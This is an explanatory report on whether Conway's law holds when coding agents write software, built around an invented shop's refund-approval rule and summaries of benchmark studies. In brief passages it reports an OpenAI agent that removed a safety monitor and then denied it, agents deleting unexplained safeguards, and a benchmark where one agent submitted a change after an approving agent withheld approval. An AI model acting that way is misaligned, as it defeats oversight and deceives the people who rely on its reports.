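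The Spec ranks those who give instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. If the shop configures its own agent, it can act as the developer and Ana as the user. A finance rule in the shop's standing instructions would then outrank her request. Ben, Chloe and the customers give the agent no instructions, so the ranking leaves them out. The Spec protects them instead by having the model consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and the circumstances of the people affected.

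That protection has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the revision now lets users explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, although this may change little in practice. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. And an agent can consider only the consequences it can foresee, which may not include the one Chloe knows about.

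### Copying accidents and removing safeguards

According to a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in situations its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. The Spec asks the model to raise overlooked consequences and help people reflect, without treating its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The same caution applies to the question about endorsement. An agent may correctly predict that customers would want faster refunds, but neither the customers nor the shop has agreed to anything yet. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

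An agent that edits existing code can make two similar errors. It can copy an accident. If the shop asks for a new delivery page, the agent may notice that the support screen keeps its own copy of the addresses, assume this is the shop's normal practice, and create a third copy. It can also remove a safeguard that looks like an accident. Suppose Ana has added the approval step for refunds above $500. An agent told to simplify the refunds file finds a pause with no comment and an arbitrary-looking number, and deletes both.

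Agents sometimes remove safeguards. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An agent may remove a safeguard for reasons other than mistaking it for clutter, so the incident does not show how common that mistake is.

Omitting a needed condition can do more harm at first than copying an accidental one. A missing approval step can cost thousands of dollars on the first day, while an extra copy of the addresses causes some confusion and the shop can delete it next month. This is a reason to leave a condition in place when nobody can yet say what it is for. But copying accidents does more harm over time, because each new file that follows the midnight schedule is another file to change later and another example that may lead the next agent to conclude that the schedule is a rule.

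## What agents get wrong when requirements are missing

The shop is an invented example, so it cannot show how often agents miss unwritten requirements. Several experiments come close to measuring this. In some, researchers gave coding agents less information than the task required and counted the failures. In others, people who maintain real software reviewed agents' changes and rejected many that had passed every test.

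### Removing detail from a specification

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, had AI agents write the same 51 small programs from four versions of the specification, each less detailed than the last. Each program was a Python class, which combines data with the operations, or methods, that use it. One class keeps student records and has six methods for tasks such as adding a student, recording a score and listing everyone who has failed a course.

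Chacón Sartori compared one agent that wrote a whole class with two agents that each wrote half of the methods and could not communicate. A program joined the two halves. One of the pair had instructions to store data in lists, and the other to use dictionaries, which store each item under a label. The single agent had neither instruction and, unlike the pair, could see the constructor, the code that sets up the data. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The table shows the average share of tests that the finished classes passed.

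| Specification | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names and inputs of methods only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The simplified descriptions no longer name the data that a method uses. For example, "add to the job_listings list" becomes "Publish positions".

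The single agent's results are the closest to the shop's situation. The agent, the tasks and the tests stayed the same, so losing the descriptions must have caused the fall from 89% to 56%. The agent could still work out a good deal from names alone. In the student records example, the full description has the method for failed courses return a list of students with any score below 60. One of the paired agents, which had not seen this description, correctly guessed the threshold of 60, presumably because it is a common pass mark, but returned a dictionary of each student's failed courses instead of a list of names. Its instruction to prefer dictionaries may explain the mistake, but nothing it had read would have corrected it.

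### Coordination cost and missing information

The two agents had to produce matching code without talking, and they could not see the constructor. To separate the effects of these disadvantages, Chacón Sartori tested all four combinations on 50 tasks and averaged the results over the four specifications.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

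When every agent could see the constructor, two agents scored about 16 points lower than one, which is the effect of having to coordinate. Hiding the constructor from the single agent lowered its score by about 11 points, which is the effect of missing information. Together these make 27 points, but the gap between the best and worst conditions is 31. The other 4 points arise because the two problems make each other slightly worse. Hiding the constructor lowered the pair's score by 15 points, compared with 11 for the single agent.

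The coordination figure is harder to interpret than the information figure because the agents' opposed habits could have caused much of the loss. Chacón Sartori argues that the habits cannot explain the loss, since it remained when both agents saw the same constructor. But both agents still had their instructions about lists and dictionaries in that condition. Testing a pair of agents without imposed habits would have settled this. The information figure, 11 points, matters more for the shop because a single agent writes the whole cancellation change.

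### Why a full specification repairs the damage

Chacón Sartori also tested what helps once two agents have written incompatible code. On 53 tasks, two agents wrote drafts from names and inputs only, and another agent merged the drafts into one class. Some merging agents received the full specification, and some received a conflict report from a program that compares the structure of the two drafts. The report might show, for example, that one draft stores students in a list and the other in a dictionary.

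| Merging agent received | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Names and inputs | 52.7% |
| Names and inputs, conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification, conflict report | 82.3% |

The conflict report did not help because it shows that the drafts disagree but not which one is right. For the student records, the merging agent passed 14 of 31 tests with neither aid, 2 with the report alone and 30 with the full specification.

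The 89% is less surprising given that a single agent with the full specification scored 88%, and a merging agent with the same specification can rewrite whatever does not fit. The result shows that written requirements are enough when somebody has them, but it is less useful to a company that never wrote them down. At the shop, a tool could report that the cancel button and the refunds file treat payments differently, but not whether finance has to approve them.

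The experiment has other limits. Besides imposing the agents' habits, it prevented them from asking each other questions, and it tested single classes, which are much smaller than real software. A repeat with Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar gap between one agent and two, but that model comes from the same company. In the published example, both agents also named their class "Unknown" and changed inputs listed in the specification, so some failures may come from how the experiment gave them the specification.

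### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

In that experiment, a change succeeded if it passed the tests, but a company can reject a change that passes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared these standards. For its *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that the four that had passed needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work. The original maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

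The table lists the problems in those four changes. The last column is a judgment about the likely cause and does not come from METR.

| Problem | Changes affected | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 of 4 | Lack of skill |
| Too few tests | 4 of 4 | Failure to follow a visible standard |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 of 4 | Failure to follow a visible standard |
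| Formatting and similar faults | 3 of 4 | Failure to follow a visible standard |
| Wordy, fragile or unreadable code | 2 of 4 | Lack of skill, or an unwritten preference |

The agent could have looked up most of what it got wrong, so unwritten requirements explain few of its mistakes. METR chose projects that discuss their work in public and document it well, and its staff judged that the tasks required no private knowledge.

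The larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 past tasks from open-source projects, with tests that decide whether a solution counts. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before, without being told which were AI-written. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR scored the agents relative to that rate. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the agents' test-passing changes.

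The maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal. Some changes did not solve the problem, which is a failure of skill. Some broke other code, which is also a failure of skill if the dependency was visible, but not if only a colleague knew about it. Many refusals concerned code quality, which covers both published standards and a maintainer's own preferences. The study therefore gives no figure for the share of refusals caused by unwritten requirements.

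The most suggestive result is that the maintainers refused about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. A project's standard therefore seems to depend partly on who is reviewing. But the tasks were old, so standards may have changed since, and the maintainers could not run the usual automated checks.

METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the change after a reviewer's comments. The newest model METR tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or answers in training.

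In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five benchmarks and had an AI agent compare each one with the task's description. When the agent suspected a fault, it wrote a new test, which counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. A second agent checked that the description required the tested behavior. By this standard, 34.4% of the solutions broke a requirement of the task.

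Yao and colleagues did not blame the solution when the description was too vague. For example, one task asked a program to write its output to a named file but did not make clear that the name could contain a colon. Many solutions could not handle colons, and the researchers recorded this as a fault in the description. The 34.4% therefore consists mainly of requirements that the agents were given and missed. A maintainer's refusal is evidence of missing team knowledge only after someone has checked that the requirement was missing.

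An agent can also fail a test and look unskilled because nobody gave it the requirement. OpenAI points out that tasks in open-source projects often grew out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the merged code and the tests do not always match. A test may then check for something that the contributors agreed on in conversation.

### Agents that have to cooperate

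A programmer may also need to know what a colleague is currently changing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but both usually require edits to the same code. Each agent sees only its own assignment but can message the other agent.

Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Exchanging messages reduced overlapping edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but failed because they had not discussed which values their code should use.

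The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its plan and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. Most of the runs failed even though the agents had exchanged the relevant information.

Newer models alone have not removed the problem. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. One agent solved 26, while an ordinary pair solved 13. A pair using Relic, a system that turns repeated problems into rules that software enforces, solved 28. On the full benchmark, excluding 183 broken tasks, Relic solved 79.1%, compared with 59.1% for the best earlier pair without a leader. Relic also changes how agents choose their next step, so the rules may not explain all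 of the improvement. But the jump from 13 to 28 with the same model suggests that the pairs had enough skill and lacked a good way of working together.

Agents in those experiments knew that they had a partner. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also covers agents that did not know this, as when two programmers in a large company each assign a task without knowing about the other's. In the paper's example, one agent is asked to make sorting ignore capitalization and the other to allow sorting in descending order. Each agent rewrites the same line, and neither version does both jobs. Other tasks require the agents to agree on an interface. The table shows how often the combined code satisfied both requests when the agents used Claude Opus 4.8.

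| Arrangement | Conflicting edits | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents told about each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |
| Second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 54% | 77% |

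In both arrangements with messages, an agent could find out what its partner was doing. On conflicting edits, agents succeeded 20% of the time when they had to find out for themselves, and 56% of the time when they received the partner's request and an instruction to solve both problems together. The best of the other message systems reached 32%. Agents usually sent their messages early, but recipients read only 21–23% of messages before their first edit and never read about a third. Similarly, an agent with access to the shop's chat may be able to reach Ben without learning what Ben knows.

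Mediratta and colleagues found similar drops with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Across six combinations of model and agent software, average success on conflicting edits fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two agents unaware of each other.

Agents lacked access to the hidden tests as well as information about a partner. When the single agent could run those tests, its success on conflicting edits rose from 62% to 98%. The researchers attribute 92% of the single agent's failures to competence, such as code in the wrong function or wrong return values. This is plausible because tests help an agent find its own mistakes. But tests also reveal exactly what the graders require, so some of the supposed mistakes may have been reasonable readings of an incomplete request.

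The researchers chose tasks that require coordination, so their figures show how agents handle such conflicts but not how often conflicts occur. Their tasks also involved two or more agents, whereas the agent at the shop works alone and people have the information it lacks.

### Missing constraints and missing evidence

*AM-Bench* (2026) tests a single agent on tasks from which the researchers have removed the goal, some of the context or a constraint. Agents more often stop before the final action when the goal is missing, but nearly always finish when a constraint is missing. In a detailed analysis of one setup, only 2.9% of runs without a constraint lacked a final action. Runs without a constraint were also the most likely to expose sensitive data.

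One task involved creating a bucket, which normally means a container for files in cloud storage. In 60 runs without the constraint, the agent never succeeded, and in 49 it finished the task but violated the missing constraint. This is an extreme result from one task, but it is consistent with the cancellation ticket. An agent can notice that a goal is missing, but a task that lacks a constraint looks complete, so the agent has no particular reason to stop or, if it can, to ask.

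Even an agent that knows something is missing may handle it badly. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) contains 250 scenarios in which four or five agents represent different people, such as a programmer, a reviewer and the code's owner. Each agent has private notes and part of the authority to release a change. In 150 of the scenarios, an agent responsible for quality, security or reliability must also approve the change. The experiment's software did not give these agents all the records they were supposed to check.

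With Claude Opus 5.5, the approving agent withheld approval in 120 of the 150 runs, and in 114 of those the team waited until it ran out of turns. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the approving agent withheld approval in 52 runs, and in 49 of those another agent submitted the change anyway. A company would want neither response, and a human colleague would probably have asked someone for the records.

Teams using GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but only 35.2% of their changes fixed the problem. This figure understates the model's ability, because 47 of the 250 changes contained lines from a header that the researchers had added to the files and could not be applied to the real code. Wang and colleagues also note that they explicitly described the approval process to the agents, so the benchmark does not test whether agents can discover unwritten norms.

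### Whether stronger models will infer what is missing

Another possible explanation for these failures is that the code contains the requirements in some form, but today's models are not good enough at finding them. If so, better models will solve the problem without any change to the organization. Anthropic's figures on open-ended tasks show how quickly agents can improve at working from vague requests.

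Some failures come from missing requirements, even where researchers have described them differently. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent all the existing code that a new function depended on, but its success rate on a benchmark of specialized software rose only from 19.1% to about 23%. In one task, the agent had to prepare texts for a search system. The project puts every search query into a template before converting it into numbers, and the texts have to go through the same template or the two will not match. The agent left out the template, and its code ran without an error but failed every test.

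No document mentions that texts and queries must use the same template. Jiang and colleagues call this tacit knowledge and write that such knowledge exists only in developers' minds, but their own remedy suggests that an agent can recover the useful knowledge from the code. They had the agent practice by rewriting functions already in the project and comparing the results with the originals. The agent then received notes from this practice whenever it worked on related code. This raised success by 16.7%, in relative terms, over the best competing method, and the practice material came from the repository, not from the developers.

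Agents also overlook information they have access to when it is far from the code they are working on. *WideSWE* (2026) collects 120 real tasks that each require changes in several repositories, and the best agent completed 42.5% of them. The agents missed necessary changes, and sometimes left a change unfinished after recognizing it was needed. A stronger model could plausibly make both mistakes less often.

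Agents can't find other requirements because nobody wrote them down. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), people who develop and use coding agents reported that much of the project knowledge they needed had never been recorded. Loading more of the repository did not supply that knowledge and could obscure relevant information. One participant would normally ask a developer why some code was written in a certain way, "but the model has no way to ask". These findings come from interviews, so they don't show what share of agent failures is caused by unrecorded knowledge.

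*RepoMAS* (2026) sorts requirements by how an agent could learn them. A request may state a requirement directly, a reader may infer it from the request or from standard knowledge of the field, or the agent may discover it during the work, for example from a tool's output. The shop's finance rule does not fit neatly into any of these groups. A strong model might well guess that a shop wants someone to approve large refunds, because many companies do, but it could not work out that this shop's limit is $500 if nobody has recorded the figure.

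A stronger model can bring its uncertainty about the requirements closer to H(R|D), the minimum possible from the documents alone, but only new information can lower that minimum.

A researcher could find out which explanation applies to a particular failure by stating the requirement to the agent and running the task again, and by having careful readers search the original material for that requirement.

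| Result | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent still breaks the requirement | Lack of skill |
| The agent obeys it, and a careful reader can find it in the documents or code | Failure of inference |
| The agent obeys it, and no reader can find it | Information that was never available |

"No reader can find it" may only mean that nobody has found it yet. A stricter test would use two invented companies with identical tickets, code and documents, where finance must approve large refunds at only one of them. An agent that has only this material and cannot ask questions has no basis for treating the companies differently, so on average it will be right about one and wrong about the other, however capable it is. If researchers can reverse a requirement without changing any document or code, the information was never available. If reversing it would force a change somewhere, as with the search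 template, a good enough reader could have noticed the requirement.

None of the experiments described here varied the structure of a human team while holding the documents fixed to see which requirements reach an agent's code, and no published study appears to have done so. Chacón Sartori did the reverse, changing the documents while keeping the agents' division of labor the same. The research on where engineers sit varied contact between people but did not track requirements. Mediratta and colleagues came closest. They kept the repository and the two requests the same while changing what each agent could see and whether it could communicate. Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished code raised success on conflicting edits from 16% to 54%. However, the links in that experiment were between agents, and the requirements were all in writing.

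## Whether Conway's law holds when agents do the work

Pairs of agents in those experiments did better or worse depending on how the researchers connected them, which resembles Conway's law with agents in place of people. But Conway's law is about the shape of a design, and the experiments measured only whether the combined code worked. Predictions about the law's future therefore still rest mostly on argument. Some writers expect it to weaken, some expect it to hold, and others expect it to apply to how companies divide up their agents and what information they give them.

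### Weakening, holding or moving

*Conway's Law Is Dying*, a blog post, argues that the law is weakening because one person, with AI acting as marketer, product manager, developer and support staff, can run a product that used to need several teams. The product stays coherent, the post argues, because nobody has territory to defend. It contrasts this with Google, which once offered nearly a dozen messaging apps. Larger companies may be moving the same way. According to the newsletter *Where the Pod Went*, engineers at Cursor, a maker of coding tools with roughly 300 staff, own features from start to finish and run their own agents, though this is a second-hand account of one company. Schieferdecker calls the very small team with many agents an organizational hypothesis that nobody has yet validated.

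Conway's law, as he stated it, holds for a one-person company. All parts of the software correspond to a single point in his mapping, so any design matches and the law predicts nothing. It still makes predictions at a company of 300, because features owned by different engineers depend on each other.

Some people expect the law to hold because people still decide what to build and who is in charge of it. Manuel Pais, co-author of *Team Topologies*, a book on organizing software teams, told the engineering site LeadDev that he expects a broader range of team sizes, "not the miracle two-person team". *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) describes how the law could still apply. A single run of an AI system may involve the business, security, operations and several other departments, and an unclear handoff between two of them can become an unclear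 dependency in the software. Another LeadDev article recommends the inverse Conway maneuver, in which each team owns a product area such as billing and its agents work inside that area.

Even if people stay in charge, they may talk to each other less. *Conway's Law Teaches a Grim Lesson About AI in Product Development* argues that a one-sentence feature description left out so much that the team had to discuss it. A long specification written by AI looks complete, so developers build what it describes without asking questions. Team boundaries would then still shape the software, but people would have fewer of the conversations that used to correct it.

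Conway's law may carry over to agents because somebody has to decide what each agent does and knows. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), agents acting as managers, specialists and interns ran a simulated consultancy by email, and each could write only to the agents on its contact list. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system of seven agents with different access to documents, only one of which may ask the user for clarification. If that agent doesn't ask about large refunds, the other six can't. These contact lists and permissions are communication structures in Conway's sense, but somebody wrote them down in advance.

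### Whose attention is scarce

Mirroring saves people's limited attention. Colfer and Baldwin note that simple systems don't need it because people can easily understand them. If an agent can take in a large program at once, more systems might be simple enough not to need mirroring.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* that programmers divide software into modules mainly because people can keep only about seven items in mind. A language model can process up to millions of tokens, or fragments of words, at once, so they think hiding the inside of a module from an agent saves no effort and forces the agent to guess. They accept that modules also limit unintended interactions and help establish who is accountable.

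The same paper criticizes systems in which agents imitate a company's departments. In one imagined case, a "product manager" agent turns a vague request into a detailed specification for a feature that has no basis in the project. A "developer" agent builds it flawlessly and a "tester" agent approves it. In a human team, someone would probably have remembered an earlier decision that ruled the feature out. The agents have no such memory, and Wang and colleagues argue that a hierarchy works only when its members remember the organization's past.

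This argument weakens one reason for mirroring, but the shop's problem remains because an agent that reads all four files at once still doesn't know what finance requires. Agents' attention is also limited in practice. They have missed necessary changes in other repositories and left colleagues' messages unread.

People's attention also remains scarce. Wang and Liu write that it is still needed to decide what a change is for, to specify, review and integrate it, to deal with incidents, and to recover the context of earlier work. Suppose the shop's agents produce 40 changes a day and Ana can properly review 10. More agents would only lengthen the queue and tempt her to approve changes from a summary. The shop could appoint more reviewers, but someone would have to divide the code among them, and each would come to know some parts better than others. The division of labor Conway described would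 then apply to reviewing code, even if it no longer applied to writing it.

The attention argument implies that Conway's law weakens where one person can understand everything that has to be decided and checked. The law should persist in larger systems, though perhaps more in reviewing code than in writing it. Agents may develop their own version of it as long as they also overlook things, but their limits differ from people's, so the divisions that suit people may not suit agents.

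### How open projects coordinate without matching ties

Many open-source projects coordinated without mirroring long before coding agents existed. In a 2010 working paper, Colfer and Baldwin call the method actionable transparency. Work is transparent if contributors can easily see and understand its current state, and actionable if they can change it themselves. Their later review describes programming contests in which rivals could read, copy and modify each other's code. The contestants had no wish to cooperate, yet the winning entry in one series was the "tangled effort of dozens of people".

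Contributors to such a project can respond to the program instead of to each other. They look at its current state, submit a change and see what happens, and they can restore an earlier version if the change does damage. Researchers call this stigmergy, a term they also use for how ants coordinate through the trails they leave.

Stigmergy works only if the tasks are epistemically independent, meaning each contributor can choose the best action without exchanging information with the others. The central parts of a program rarely allow this. Open projects typically have a small core of contributors who work across the whole system and talk often, while most people make small changes at the edges. These projects still need conversation, but mainly among the people who work on the most interdependent code.

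The table lists conditions drawn from Colfer and Baldwin's account. The assessments of agents are not theirs.

| Condition | Do coding agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| They can see and understand the work | Largely, for files they have access to |
| They can change it and test the result quickly | Yes |
| They can undo a harmful change | In the code, yes, but the shop cannot easily recover a refund |
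| They can communicate with other contributors | Only if someone arranges it, and they may ignore messages |
| They can choose well without asking anyone | Not if the choice depends on an unwritten requirement |
| A core group knows the whole system and keeps talking | Only if people provide one |

Agents are well suited to changing and testing code, but the cancellation ticket isn't independent, because the right design depends on a decision by finance that the repository doesn't show. If the shop recorded that decision as a check in the code, an agent could handle the ticket alone. Colfer and Baldwin argue more generally that people can manage a well-understood dependency with a rule but need to communicate about a new one.

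Wang and colleagues propose making the repository itself carry more of this information. When an agent adds a workaround, the repository would attach a weight to it that fades like an ant's trail:

M(t) = M₀ × e^(−λΔt)

M₀ is the initial weight, Δt is the elapsed time, and λ is the decay rate, which depends on how much the underlying data still varies. A weight near zero means the next agent can remove the workaround. The proposal includes an imagined example, a weather-observation system meant to last a century, but no experiment. It also puts rules that seldom apply at risk. If the shop makes only one very large refund a year, an agent could mistake an approval step for a solution to a problem that has gone away and delete it just before the shop needs it.

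### The Augmented Conway hypothesis

Wang and Liu turn the idea that the law extends to agents into something researchers could test. Their Augmented Conway hypothesis, published in September 2026, involves four networks:

- Human communication: who talks to whom.
- Agent delegation: who assigns which work to which agent.
- Context dependency: which work relies on the same information.
- Software dependency: which parts depend on each other or change together.

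The first three networks may help coordinate the dependencies in the fourth. Because the networks connect different kinds of things, researchers would have to convert them all into links between the same units, such as files. Suppose Ana gives one agent the checkout and refunds files, while Ben and Chloe each use a separate agent for their own file. Ana has talked to Ben but not Chloe. Ana's and Chloe's agents read the same description of the order states.

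| Files that depend on each other | Human communication | Same agent | Shared context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout and refunds | Not needed, Ana owns both | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds and ledger | Yes | No | No |
| Refunds and support screen | No | No | Yes |

A conventional congruence study would count refunds and the support screen as a gap. If Wang and Liu's hypothesis is right, the shared description may partly fill it. Researchers could support the hypothesis by showing that delegation and shared context help predict rework, integration conflicts, delays or defects even after accounting for human communication. Finding no such improvement in well-measured data would count against it. Wang and Liu present the hypothesis as untested, and they don't assume that a mismatch between the networks directly causes failures.

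A positive result would need careful interpretation because software can log every assignment and every file an agent reads, whereas many human conversations leave no record. If Ana and Chloe agreed on the order states over lunch and then wrote the description for their agents, researchers would have a record of the description but not of the conversation. An improvement that came from the conversation would then seem to come from the shared context. A better test would give agents the same tasks, randomly choose which agents receive the shared context, and keep the contact between people the same.

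### Contradictions in agents' instructions

Teams might also influence agents through the instructions they write. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined the system prompts of three coding agents, which are standing instructions from the agents' makers. Claude Code's prompt had 1,490 lines, compared with 298 for OpenAI's Codex CLI and 245 for Google's Gemini CLI. Mason divided the Claude Code prompt into 56 blocks and found 21 places where blocks interfered with each other. Four were direct contradictions. General instructions required the agent always to use a task-tracking tool, but the instructions for saving code and opening pull requests prohibited it. Another 13 were rules repeated in slightly different words. For example, a rule about reading a file before editing it appeared three times.

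Mason cites Conway in comparing such prompts to large programs that accumulate contradictions as teams add features separately. Mason says the contradictory parts were "evidently authored by different teams or at different times". This is a plausible guess from the text of the prompt, but the paper has no data on who wrote which part. One author who forgot an earlier rule could have produced the same contradiction, which would also fit "at different times". The comparison between companies doesn't help much either. Claude Code's prompt was five or six times as long as the others, which left more room for contradictions whoever wrote it, and it was the only one Mason checked with the systematic method.

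The prompt's editing history could show whether the division into teams caused the contradictions. If it did, blocks by different teams should contradict each other more often than blocks of similar age by the same team. Until someone checks, the contradictions show only that an agent's instructions can conflict. Such conflicts could still matter to a company. If the shop's finance staff wrote that refunds must wait for approval and its support staff wrote that refunds must be immediate, the agent might follow either instruction without reporting the conflict.

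### One agent for everyone or one for each person

The way a company assigns agents to people can affect the result, no matter who wrote the instructions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group (a "coordinator") with a team in which each person had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, where people shared something that could not fully satisfy everyone. In one version of the teams, the agents could message each other. The table shows how close two models came to the best possible result in three of the settings, with messages allowed.

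| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's full calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

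The setting with test machines is the closest to ordinary software work. Four people each wanted a fix merged before a deadline, but the machines could not test every fix in time. The coordinator, which saw all four requests, almost always merged the more valuable fix first, while the teams did so for only 19–49% of pairs of merged fixes. When the researchers told every agent the release manager's priorities and a lead agent announced which fix to drop, teams using either model reached 97%. Teams using Opus 5 did about as well with the priorities alone. The agents could evidently do the work but had lacked a shared order of importance.

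Messaging did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams whose agents could not message each other succeeded 81% of the time, against 70% for teams whose agents could, in the runs available for both. The agents without messaging still had the calendar and shared patient notes. This fits Colfer and Baldwin's account of coordination through visible work, although teams without messaging did worse in the budget setting, which had no such notes.

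The experiment with personal assistants comes close to testing a specification channel among agents. The researchers kept the users' requests the same, changed how the agents were connected, and tracked whether one particular request affected the final order. In the teams, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view when ordering only 47–67% of the time. The researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

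Paliskara and colleagues chose settings that create competition between users, so their results don't show that one agent is always better. In the research on AI consultancies, simulated organizations were more effective than individual agents, though less aligned. The coordinator's advantage also depended on receiving everyone's request. At the shop, Ana's agent works on every file, as a coordinator would, but only Ana has told it what she wants.

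### Congruence when an agent does the editing

The standard measure of congruence, which finds coordination requirements from the files people edit, can miss this problem completely. Colfer and Baldwin suggest that when a machine performs a task, researchers should treat looking after the machine as a person's task and study the ties between people. If researchers apply that advice by crediting the agent's edits to Ana, the matrix of who works on which files becomes:

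| A | Checkout | Refunds | Ledger | Support screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dependencies between the files have not changed. Multiplying A by the dependency matrix D gives Ana the row 1, 3, 1, 1 and leaves Ben and Chloe with zeros. Multiplying by Aᵀ then gives:

| CR | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 0 | 0 |
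| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three dependencies now connect Ana to herself, so no coordination requirement remains and congruence is undefined. Yet the shop still needs what Ben and Chloe know. Giving the agent its own row wouldn't help, because every dependency would then connect the agent to itself.

An undefined score at least shows that something is wrong. The result is more misleading if Ben also edits the ledger himself during the same period. His row in A becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, and the calculation gives only one pair who need to coordinate, Ana and Ben. If they talk, congruence is 1. When the matrix recorded who looked after each file, the same conversation gave a score of 1/2, because coordination with Chloe was also required. A manager watching the score would see it rise to 1 although nobody had spoken to Chloe.

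The formula worked for human programmers because editing a file was a reasonable sign of knowing about it and being responsible for it. Ana's agent can edit the ledger without giving her any of Ben's knowledge or authority. A useful measure must therefore record who edits each file separately from who is responsible for it, so that Ben and Chloe still count when Ana's agent does all the editing. This conclusion is the report's own inference from the formula, and none of the congruence studies described earlier tested it.

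## Writing the missing requirements down, or asking for them

With a better measure of congruence, the shop could see that Ana's agent lacks what Ben and Chloe know, but it would still need to get that knowledge to the agent. It could write the missing requirements down in advance, in a standing file or in a specification for each change. It could also let the agent search the company's tickets and chats, or have the agent ask someone.

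### What context files contain

A context file is usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent's software loads it at the start of every session, so the model has the contents without searching for them. A typical file gives the commands for building and testing the program, lists the main folders and adds some rules.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, summarize several surveys of these files. Of 2,303 files, 68% covered architecture, meaning how developers have divided the system into parts, but few covered security or performance. In a census of popular GitHub repositories, 74% of the instructions had no stated reason. Developers said they changed rules mainly to correct an agent's errors. They seldom delete old rules, so the files keep growing.

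The shop could add the line "Finance must approve refunds above $500" to its context file. But if its programmers add rules the way most developers do, they probably won't add this one until such a refund has gone out without approval.

### How well context files match the code

Ghimire and Damian checked two kinds of statement in the context files of 3,346 open-source projects. A path claim names a file or folder in the repository. A dependency rule forbids one part of the system from importing code from another part or from an outside library.

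A program could not find 5.3% of the 41,090 paths. Many of these were false alarms, such as example paths. The researchers checked a sample of the missing paths by hand and found that 42% were real errors, which puts the true error rate at about 2.2%. The rate for READMEs, the introductions that projects write for people, was similar at 3.5%.

The researchers also followed 44,732 path claims that were correct when written, half of them for 1.7 months or longer. Only 2.6% became wrong because someone removed or moved the file. Developers tended to correct these errors immediately or leave them. They fixed 61%, usually in the same commit (a saved set of changes) that altered the code, and the errors that remained at the end of the study had typically been there for two months.

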